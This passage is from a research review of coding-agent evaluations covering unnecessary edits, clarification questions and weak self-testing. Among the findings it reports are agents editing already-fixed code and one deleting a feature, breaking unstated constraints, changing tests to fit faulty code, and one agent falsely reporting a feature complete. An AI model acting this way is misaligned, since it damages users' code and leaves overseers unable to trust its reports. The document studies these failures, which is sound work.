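The escalation tool barely helped when the reported bug was already gone. Agents ended the run appropriately in 10.7% of those cases without the tool and 11.5% with it. The best response was to say that the bug was absent and leave the code alone, which an agent can do without outside help.

ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, has posted early results from tests on 235 tasks in which the code already contained the correct fix. The agent received the original bug report and succeeded if it changed nothing except tests or documentation. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 24% of the time. The rate rose to 77% when the instructions told it to check whether the bug still existed and to make no change if it didn't. When the instructions told it only to reproduce the bug before fixing it, the rate was 30%.

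The full study, by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found higher starting rates on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The different choice of tasks may account for this. The effect of permission was smaller but still clear:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
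| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The agent often recognised that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was fixed in 79.5% of runs under the third instruction and 81.0% under the fourth, but it left the code alone far more often under the fourth. More reasoning made little difference for GPT-5.4 mini, which left the code alone between 61.5% and 65.8% of the time across four levels of reasoning effort.

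ETH SRI blames training that rewards models for producing patches but not for concluding that none is needed. Seven (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren’t Broken. The Instructions Are*, attributes the behaviour more to the request. A request to fix a bug implies that there is one, and a junior engineer might also change something to avoid reporting that nothing needed fixing. Seven argues that the model could already recognise finished work, and that a better instruction let it use that ability.

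Another experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues casts doubt on the last part of that argument. They left an incorrect fix in the code for 150 tasks, so that the agent should have made a change. The share of runs in which agents edited the code can then be compared for correct and incorrect fixes:

| Model and instruction | Edited code with a correct fix | Edited code with an incorrect fix |
|---|---|---|
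| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fix or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, fix or report that it is gone | 11.5% | 6.4% |

A perfect agent would score 0% in the first column of results and 100% in the second, but these agents edited incorrect code no more often than correct code. Permission to leave the code unchanged reduced edits in both columns, so it made agents more willing to leave code alone but no better at judging when they should. The incorrect fixes came from tasks a weaker model had failed, and some were probably hard to spot. Even so, an instruction that improves results on finished code can make them worse on unfinished code.

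Newer models still make unnecessary edits. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them. Over 25 runs per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 100% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five runs, Claude Fable 5.1 deleted the feature. When an outside checker found nothing to fix, all three models left the code alone every time. Five pull requests are a small sample, and the instruction again implied that something needed fixing.

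### Do stopping too early and too late share a cause?

Much of this behaviour fits a single habit of making changes until a check passes, then stopping. On a long task, the agent's checks can pass before it has met every requirement, so it stops too early. On a blocked task, no check can pass, so it continues until its budget runs out. When a bug is already fixed, the agent still changes the code because it expects to make a change before a check passes. Training that rewards only passing tests could plausibly produce this habit.

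The remedies tried so far also suggest that the two errors are linked, because reducing one tends to increase the other. The escalation tool greatly reduced pointless persistence but led to ten premature handoffs. Letting the agent change nothing prevented many unnecessary edits, but the agent also left more incorrect fixes in place. Both remedies make stopping more acceptable without giving the agent a better test of whether the work is done.

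The habit doesn't explain every case. In about a quarter of the failed steps in Multi-step SWE, the agent named a specific problem but stopped with time left. No passing check had prompted it to stop. The calculation above would favour continuing, because an agent that knows its code is faulty has little to lose from another attempt. It might still stop if training had penalised long runs or if it thought another attempt was unlikely to succeed, but none of these experiments measured either.

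Multi-step SWE and ImpasseBench have no models in common, so it is also unclear whether the same models stop too early on long tasks and persist too long on blocked ones.

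## What do agents do when the request leaves requirements out?

An agent that works until its checks pass can check only the requirements it has identified. When a request omits a requirement, the agent can ask the user, search the code and documents it has access to, or assume an answer and carry on.

### Asking, searching and assuming

In the invoice example, the user never specified how many decimals the amounts need. The agent could settle this with one question, but work may stop until the user sees it and replies. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much.

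Searching spares the user a question but takes computing time, and it can turn up the wrong answer. An agent that reads the billing application's display code will find two decimals, which is correct for the screen but not for the accountant. Assuming takes no extra time at first, but if the assumption is wrong, the user will later face either rework or damage from an error that nobody spotted.

A simple rule shows when a question is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess to the user, and c the cost of a question. Asking pays if:

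pL > c.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong guess about decimals takes an hour to correct. Asking then saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 1 in 30. If the question is about the colour of the export button, and a wrong guess takes one minute to fix, asking never saves time. A quick search can lower the chance of a wrong guess before the agent decides whether to ask. Pu and colleagues rank the details in a request in a similar way, multiplying how badly a wrong value would hurt the task by how hard the value is to guess.

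### Six ways to leave something out

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to different gaps in a request, using 48 tasks adapted from two existing benchmarks. About half the tasks involve files, code repositories, servers or broken software, and the rest involve reports, documents and schedules. The main results combine both groups.

Each task has a fully specified request and six weakened versions, two each for the goal (what result the user wants), the context (which inputs and sources to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not do). In each pair, one version makes the information ambiguous and the other leaves out a key part of it.

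In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous-goal version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the missing-goal version names the file but gives no task. In a scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The ambiguous-constraint version forbids only clearly secret material, and its tool descriptions present both resources as part of the submission process. The missing-constraint version drops the prohibition.

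Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per task and version, for 20,160 runs in all. They scored completion and compliance separately. Completion, T, is 1 if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance, S, is 1 if the agent broke none of the original constraints, including any that the request no longer mentioned. Success, J = TS, requires both. Another label, C, is 1 if the agent asked the user for information or permission. Nobody answered these requests.

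To estimate what answers would have been worth, the researchers matched each run with the three runs of the same task, model and harness that used the full request. If F is the share of those three runs that succeeded, the estimated success is:

J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF.

If the agent asked and then failed, the run counts as 0.67 instead of 0 when two of its three matched runs succeeded. Runs in which the agent never asked keep their own results. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

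| Request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
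| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Task completion fell most when the request left out the goal. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because an agent with no stated goal should ask for one and can't finish without a reply.

When the context was ambiguous, agents searched for what was missing and used 69% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes and the user usually pays for) than with the full request, but they completed only 30.4% of runs. Huang and colleagues planted decoy sources in the tasks. They closely examined only one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, and found that the agent consulted a decoy in 75.3% of the ambiguous-context runs they could compare.

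Leaving constraints out of the request reduced success the most and was the hardest omission to spot from the output, which looked finished. Agents completed 77.5% of these runs, slightly more than with the full request, but every completed run broke a rule from the original request.

The zero compliance rate for missing constraints is partly due to how the researchers wrote those requests. In the scheduling task, the missing-constraint version also encourages the agent to use any validation material that looks useful, which the original rule forbade, so the agent is hardly at fault for using it. Agents complied in 46.6% of runs with the ambiguous version, which is a fairer test because it still warns that some material is off limits.

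### Do agents ask when they should?

Agents usually go ahead without asking about the missing requirements. Even when the request stated no goal, they asked in fewer than a third of runs. They asked least about missing constraints, where a wrong guess often led them to access something forbidden. This suggests that agents ask when a gap stops them from working, not when a wrong guess would do harm. They can keep working without knowing a constraint, but without a goal they have no obvious next step.

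Some agents didn't ask for help even when they were stuck. GLM-5.3 in Codex left 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal unfinished without breaking a rule. It asked for help in 55 of those 112 runs but not in the other 57.

When requests left out goals, the agents' success rate was 12.5%. Answers to the questions they asked would have raised it to an estimated 36.6%. If agents had asked in every run, the estimate would be 76.5%, the same as the success rate with the full request. When requests left out constraints, answers would have raised the success rate to only an estimated 3.2%, because so few agents asked.

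How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six weakened versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. Asking may also depend on whether anyone seems to be there to answer. Huang and colleagues ran Codex in a non-interactive mode, which could discourage questions, so these rates may be lower than in a live session.

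### How much do answers recover?

Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who replied. They took complete requests for long tasks and had a language model mark removable details, then delete one or two of them. In one example, the original request asks for sky-blue header cells and gives the colour code, and the shortened one asks only for a change of colour.

Agents then attempted each shortened request several times. Pu and colleagues classed the omission as critical if every attempt failed, divergent if agents sometimes succeeded and the outcomes varied, and benign if agents reliably succeeded anyway. They discarded requests that had turned into different but complete tasks. For example, "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes a clear request for all users once the ages are removed.

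The final set has 285 shortened requests. In the main experiment, agents attempted them with and without a tool for asking the user questions. A language model played the user and based its answers on the original request.

The agents' instructions also warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the tool to ask for it, a hint that ordinary users seldom give. The results therefore show what agents can recover when told to look for gaps, but not how often they would notice a gap unprompted. The agents in *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark of clarification in coding, also had instructions to ask when details were missing.

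Answers helped much more on some kinds of task than on others. These figures are averages across models, and a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Tasks | Full request | Details deleted | Details deleted, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |
| Office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
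| Tasks using outside tools and services (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |

Deleting details hurt performance least on the software tasks. One reason is that fewer of them lacked a critical detail (31 of 100, compared with 40 of 85 office requests and 50 of 100 in MCP-Atlas). The agent can also find some answers in the repository. A search can often locate a file but is less likely to reveal what behaviour the user wants. When the deleted detail concerned an input, such as a file's location, models still solved between 78% and 91% of the software requests, compared with between 57% and 64% when it concerned the goal.

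Only one of the four models tested on software asked often:

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Solved without questions | Solved with questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2's gain of 22 points probably overstates how much asking questions helped. Without the tool for asking questions, it solved none of the 31 requests classed as critical and all 69 of the others. The researchers may have used GPT-5.2's own attempts to sort the requests, which would explain this split. If so, GPT-5.2 would have solved some of the 31 on another try, even without asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the 31 without the tool. Still, GPT-5.2 solved 71% of the critical requests once it could ask questions, and luck alone seems unlikely to explain so large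 a rise.

The other three models hardly asked, even though their instructions warned them about missing details. On MCP-Atlas, the same three asked in 50% to 73% of runs. They may have learned to look for answers in the code when working on software. This worked fairly well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved more of the shortened requests without asking questions than any other model did.

### Should agents simply ask more?

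The best evidence for asking more comes from Li and colleagues' 100 freelance jobs. They ran two of their nine models under four conditions, with these shares of jobs passing every acceptance test:

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions allowed during coding | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

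In the main experiment, which covered all nine models, agents had instructions to clarify important details before coding and no limit on the number of questions. But in typical conversations, they stopped asking when the simulated client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the rest from the project files, but their results improved further when they received all the requirements, which suggests that they had left useful questions unasked.

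Asking more often is not enough, though, because many of the questions agents ask are unnecessary or miss what matters. *CONTRA* (2026) describes agents that ask about things the request or an earlier reply has already settled. Pu and colleagues had a language model judge 280 runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions. The judge flagged excessive questions in 38% of the runs and questions about the wrong details in 47%.

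Extra questions also bring diminishing returns. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, Pu and colleagues varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user's availability. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and the answers raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points. With no information about availability, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 80 more questions, for a total of 266, but the gain rose only to 25.6 points.

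*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. The researchers trained a model to favour questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The method in *CONTRA* also filters out unnecessary questions, and it found more of the needed ones than the Claude Code and OpenHands harnesses did with the same model.

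When agents can ask questions also matters. Both models in the freelance study did much worse when they could keep asking while they coded, and they answered questions about the requirements less accurately afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. Another possibility is that the agents asked less at the start because they could ask later, and so built on wrong guesses. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), in which a simulated user reveals requirements bit by bit, found that agents eventually learned most of what the user wanted, but forgot requirements and introduced bugs as they received more feedback.

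Some users also don't want to make these decisions. One simulated user in *SWE-DIVE* (2026), based on behaviour in real coding sessions, gives broad instructions and leaves most implementation choices to the agent. Asking this user a long list of questions would hand back work they meant to delegate.

### Gaps that nobody has noticed

These experiments probably overstate how much clarification helps, because the simulated users answer from a complete list of requirements. Real users may not have thought of everything. Li and colleagues based their tasks on real conversations between clients and freelancers. On average, about 31% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation. Clients may have thought of some of these late, and others may have seemed too obvious to mention, as experts' working knowledge often does.

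A user can often answer a question about a requirement the request leaves out, but only if the agent asks. The rule for asking, pL > c, depends on the agent's own estimate of p. An agent that doesn't notice the missing requirement effectively sets p to zero, so it won't ask however large L is. That may be why agents asked in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints.

The agent in the invoice example could ask many sensible questions about columns, file names and date formats without learning that the company bills in fractions of a cent. To ask about rounding, it would first have to notice that the function it reused rounds the amounts. The user has probably never seen that function, but the agent can read it before deciding what to ask.

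## Why do an agent's own tests miss its mistakes?

An agent can write dozens of tests for a requirement it has misunderstood, and every one may pass. The agent bases each test's expected result on its own understanding of the requirement. If that understanding is wrong, the code and the tests are wrong in the same way, so the tests can pass despite the mistake.

In the invoice example, the agent sorts by date of payment instead of date of issue, and ten more of its own tests of the sort order would pass just as the first one did. But those tests would catch a slip such as sorting the oldest payment first, because the code would then differ from what the agent intended.

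### How many faults escape?

Let m be the share of faulty programs in which the code and the tests share a misreading, and let d be the share of the other faults that the tests catch. The tests catch none of the shared misreadings, so the share of faults that escape is:

E = m + (1 − m)(1 − d).

In a hypothetical example, m is 30% and d is 80%. Of 100 faulty programs, 30 contain a shared misreading, and the tests miss all 30. The tests catch 56 of the other 70 and miss 14. In total, they miss 44 faulty programs, more than the 20 that an 80% catch rate for ordinary faults might suggest.

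Better tests can only reduce the 14 escaped faults that don't come from shared misreadings. If the tests caught 90% of these other faults, 37 faults in total would escape, and if they caught all of them, 30 still would. Halving the shared misreadings to 15% of faults without improving the tests would bring the total down to 32, which is almost as low. To do that, the agent has to get its expected results from somewhere other than its own understanding, such as a specification, a reference program or the user.

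Shared misreadings also make a passing result weaker evidence that the code is correct. Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are faulty and the tests never reject correct code. All 600 correct programs pass, and so do 176 of the faulty ones (44%), so 23% of passing programs are faulty. Without shared misreadings, the figure would be 12%.

### Separate programmers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced a related problem long before coding agents existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. This works best if the programs fail independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on only one in a million.

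In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for software that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

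Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But Knight and Leveson found that programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

An agent's code and tests are usually written less independently than these programs were, because one model writes both in the same session with the same reading of the request. They probably share errors more often, but the experiment can't show how much more often because it compared programs with each other, not with tests.

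### More tests of the same kind

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, had language models write 50 tests, including the expected outputs, for each of a large set of programming-contest problems. They then ran the tests on wrong solutions that contestants had submitted, an average of about 37 per problem. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions, and they caught all of them on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed the models' tests easily but did much worse on official contest tests. The models (DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen2.5) are old, so current ones may do better.

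Adding tests brings smaller and smaller gains when they tend to catch the same faults. In the approximation that Ma and colleagues use, n tests are worth only this many independent ones:

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the tests. If one test catches a fault with probability p, the whole set catches it with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. However many tests there are, n_eff never exceeds 1/ρ.

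For example, if p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1, ten tests catch the fault 69% of the time and 100 tests catch it 87% of the time. An unlimited number of tests would catch it only 89% of the time, the same as ten independent tests.

Ma and colleagues observed this levelling off with random inputs whose expected outputs came from a correct solution, so it happens even when every expected output is right. When an agent supplies its own expected outputs, misreadings shared by its code and tests lower the limit further.

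### Three cases from long tasks

In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues compared failed runs with runs that passed the same step. The main difference was that successful agents tended to check their work against an outside oracle or compare two versions of the software, while failing agents relied on their own expectations.

In one failed run, Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail system that supports IMAP, a protocol for reading mail stored on a server. RFC 6851, a published standard, specifies the order of arguments for IMAP's MOVE command, which moves messages to another folder. The agent had the standard in its workspace but wrote a test that expected the opposite order. It then introduced a fault by reversing the order in its code to match the test.

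In another run, Claude Fable 5.1 was building a layout engine for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The engine sized floats, which are boxes that text flows around, incorrectly, but it passed every public test. Only two public tests covered float layout, while 22 hidden tests did. The agent stopped because it treated a small sample of tests as if they covered the whole feature. It hadn't written the public tests, so the problem wasn't that it had misread the requirements the same way in both its code and the tests.

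The third case involves DWARF, a format that debuggers use to connect a compiled program to its source code. A Claude Fable 5.1 run failed because of an error in handling range lists, which record where parts of the program sit in memory. An agent that passed the step built the same programs in DWARF 4 and DWARF 5 and compared the two builds. That comparison exposes the range-list error even if the agent doesn't know the correct output in advance.

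An outside check can also be too narrow. On a task to build TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a failing Gemini 4 Argon run tested its code only against OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. A passing Claude Opus 5.5 run used BoGo, an existing conformance test suite, and fixed the bugs it exposed. Zeng and colleagues present all these runs as examples and do not count how many failures had the same cause.

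### Faulty finite element programs

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) counted the causes in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, a study of finite element analysis, which is a method for calculating how a physical object, such as a beam or a plate, responds to forces. A program divides the object into a mesh of small pieces, sets up equations for each piece and solves them together.

The study has 17 tasks, such as calculating how a thin plate bends or how a metal bar stays deformed after a load. The instructions specify the physical problem, the numerical method, and the format and order of the inputs and outputs, so agents had less to guess than they would with an ordinary request. To grade a program, the benchmark runs it on a fixed set of inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference program.

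Fifteen models first attempted each task five times, writing the program in a single reply without running any code. Six of them then repeated the tasks as agents in two harnesses. Hamdi and colleagues built the first, SimpleAgent, which lets the agent run Python code and submit a program. It accepts a submission only if the agent has run some code and the latest run ended without an error. The second, OpenHands, is a general-purpose harness with file editing, a command line and web browsing.

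Being able to run code raised the six models' average success rate from 59% in a single reply to 70% in SimpleAgent and 63% in OpenHands, where 83 of the 510 runs hit a limit on tokens or time. But 249 (27%) of the 926 programs that agents submitted in the two harnesses failed the benchmark's checks, 146 in SimpleAgent and 103 in OpenHands. The agents had done some checking of their own in all 249 runs.

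### Six ways the checks failed

Hamdi and colleagues sorted the 249 failures into six categories. A failure can belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Problem with the agent's checks | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage: the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% (182) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for moving structures only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
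| Generic consistency checks: the agent took general properties as proof that the numbers were right | 70.3% (175) | GLM-5.2 checked that a matrix was symmetric and that the program handled rigid movements and a unit cube, but it also failed on a distorted mesh |
| Shared errors: the code and the expected results had the same mistake | 28.5% (71) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate its expected results, and the program failed four of five benchmark checks |
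| Test accommodation: the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% (30) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Untested changes: the agent edited the code after its last test | 6.0% (15) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed, and the program then gave a negative value for accumulated strain |
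| Ineffective assertions: the test was too lenient to detect a real error | 4.4% (11) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed |

The two largest categories often occur together. In 137 runs, the agent tested too few situations and also relied on properties that a wrong program can have. An asymmetric matrix would reveal a mistake here, but many faulty programs produce symmetric matrices too.

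Harness rules probably contributed to the untested changes. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, which checks that the latest run ended without an error, but not that the agent submitted the code it had tested. A harness could prevent this by accepting only the exact version that passed.

### How reliable are the categories?

Three language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, each read every failed run and assigned it categories. Their labels matched exactly for 104 runs, and GPT-6 Astra assigned the final labels for the other 145. The researchers had read more than 20 runs themselves while writing the category definitions.

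Agreement among the three judges, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61 for inadequate coverage, 0.67 for generic checks and 0.73 for shared errors. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These values are reasonable but leave room for error, particularly in the two largest categories.

The judges could also see the reference program and which benchmark inputs the submitted program had failed. A judge who knows that a program failed on a distorted mesh can easily conclude that the agent should have tested one. In hindsight, most faults that tests miss can look like gaps in coverage, so the 73.1% is weaker evidence than it seems.

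Hamdi and colleagues also labelled only failures. Agents that wrote correct programs may have relied on narrow tests and generic checks just as often, but had no faults to miss. Labelling a sample of the 677 successful runs the same way would show whether weak checks are more common when the program is wrong.

The 28.5% for shared errors is a share of the faults that escaped, while the 30% in the invented calculation is a share of all faults, so the two are not directly comparable. In that calculation, shared misreadings make up 30 of the 44 escaped faults, or 68%. If the agents' tests caught 80% of all other faults in the finite element programs, a 28.5% share of the escaped faults would mean that only about 7% of faulty programs contained a shared error. The true share is unknown because the study did not count the faults that agents found and fixed before submitting. The share may also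 be higher for ordinary requests, which leave more room for misreading than these detailed instructions did.

### Is the best programmer also the best tester?

In a separate part of the study, the 15 models wrote tests for the same 17 tasks. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty versions that the researchers had prepared for it. Requiring both ruled out tests that always pass or always fail.

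| Model | Tests that met both conditions | Programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but only about half of its tests were good. GPT-5.6 Luna was much weaker at programming but ranked third of the 15 models at writing tests.

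The contrast is sharper on some individual tasks. In the version of the plate-bending task that supplied all the helper functions, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all five trials, but none of its tests met both conditions. GPT-6 Astra never wrote a correct program for the shape functions of one type of triangular element, but all its tests for that task were good. A model may be able to test for a correct result without being able to produce one. This is a reason to have different models write the program and the tests, which Hamdi and colleagues also tried.

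The test scores don't measure everything an agent has to do when it checks its own work. The instructions named the behaviour that each test should cover, so the models did not have to think of it themselves. The researchers also supplied the faulty versions, so a model that catches those faults may still miss its own, particularly if it misread the task.

### One success in three, or three in three?

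Agents often succeed in one attempt and fail in the next, so a single success rate leaves out how consistent they are. Hamdi and colleagues report two further measures. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and Pass^k estimates the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of n trials on a task, then:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

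C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The final score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five trials, a success rate of 60%. There are ten possible groups of three trials. Since only two trials failed, every group contains at least one success, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups contains three successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on Pass@3 but 77.1% on Pass^3. For GPT-5.6 Luna, using SimpleAgent instead of a single reply raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6%, while Pass^3 barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.2%. Luna was more likely to get a program right at least once when it could run and test its code, but it was not more consistent.

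A high Pass@3 is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. The agent's own tests may not reveal this, because an attempt whose code and tests share a misreading of the task passes just as a correct one does. The ordinary success rate is the relevant measure for a user who runs the agent once and relies on the result, and Pass^k is the relevant measure for one who uses it repeatedly without checking.

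### Do agents that write more tests solve more tasks?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ImpasseBench, studied this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They first examined 3,000 runs by six models in a simple harness. The instructions recommended testing edge cases but left the details to the agent.

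| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

Models that wrote tests more often did not solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, but its solve rate was within three percentage points of the best model's. The three models that solved the fewest tasks wrote test files most often. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison what effect the tests had.

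The researchers therefore did another 2,000 runs, giving four of the models different instructions. When they told GPT-5.2 to write a test file, it went from not writing one to writing one in 93.2% of the 500 tasks. It still solved 359 tasks in total, because it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Gemini 3 Pro, with a similar instruction, solved five fewer tasks. When told not to write new tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer.

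None of these differences is statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a modest benefit from tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of writing fewer tests runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Writing fewer tests also reduced input tokens per task by 49.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 32.9% for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner.

Many of the test files did little automatic checking. A test can contain an assertion, which fails if a result differs from the expected one, or it can simply print the result for the agent to read. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyse used more print statements than assertions. In the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files averaged about 20 print statements and five assertions. Printing values can help an agent understand unfamiliar code, but the agent still has to judge whether each value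 is right, relying on the same understanding it used to write the code.

These results fit the idea that an agent's own tests add little independent information, but another possible explanation is that the instructions changed where agents checked their work more than how much they checked it. Chen and colleagues counted only new test files, and an agent that wrote none could still run the project's existing tests or try out its code with short commands. That explanation would also explain why the finite element study found a clearer benefit, since it compared agents that could run code with models that could not, whereas every agent in the SWE-bench study could run code.

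### Tests written from a specification

If shared misreadings are the problem, tests should improve when their expected results come from outside the agent. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested this with small Python functions. A model wrote each function from a short request that left out some rules for unusual inputs. In one example, the function had to turn "a-b" into the list of whole numbers from a to b. Claude Opus 4.8's code handled a reversed range such as "5-1" but crashed with an unclear error on malformed text such as "1-2-3".

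A separate model then wrote tests under one of two conditions. In the first, it received only the request and a reminder to test invalid inputs and edge cases. In the second, it also received the full rules and wrote one test for each. Both conditions used the same number of tests. The tester was never given the function, because a model shown faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended behaviour. A model repaired the function when tests failed, and a hidden test suite checked the final version.

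With the rules, the final code was correct 38 percentage points more often for each of the three Claude models that wrote the functions. Doubling the number of tests written without the rules hardly helped, and even eight sets of those tests combined fell far short of the tests written with the rules. In another comparison, a tester that saw the rules as a plain paragraph caught 27 of 30 bugs, and one that saw them as a checklist caught all 30. A tester that planned its tests in advance but did not see the rules caught only two.

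The rules also prevented tests from rejecting correct code. Tests written without the rules rejected 33% of the functions that were already correct, while tests written from them rejected none. Wrong rejections can do harm if an agent then changes correct code to pass the test, as Qwen 3.8 Max did with the IMAP command.

The testers without the rules had no reliable way to know some of the requirements, so the 38-point gain reflects having a specification more than better testing skill. Haeri and Ghelichi found that the rules made no difference on problems where the request was already clear and the difficulty lay in the algorithm.

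They also tried six tasks whose rules came from published standards, such as the one for ISBN book numbers. Tests written from the rules caught every bug, while tests written without them caught 32%. An agent could look up such standards itself, but having a standard available doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Qwen 3.8 Max had the IMAP standard in its workspace and still changed the code to match its own test.

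## Does review catch what the agent missed, and does it matter who reviews?

An agent may still miss a fault when someone asks it to recheck its work. In one session that Tang and colleagues analysed, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had gone through the documentation checklist and the relevant code and had run checks. It concluded that all 10 tasks were in place and that the feature was complete from end to end. The developer then reported that adding an extra IP address caused an error because the database had no `extra_ips` column.

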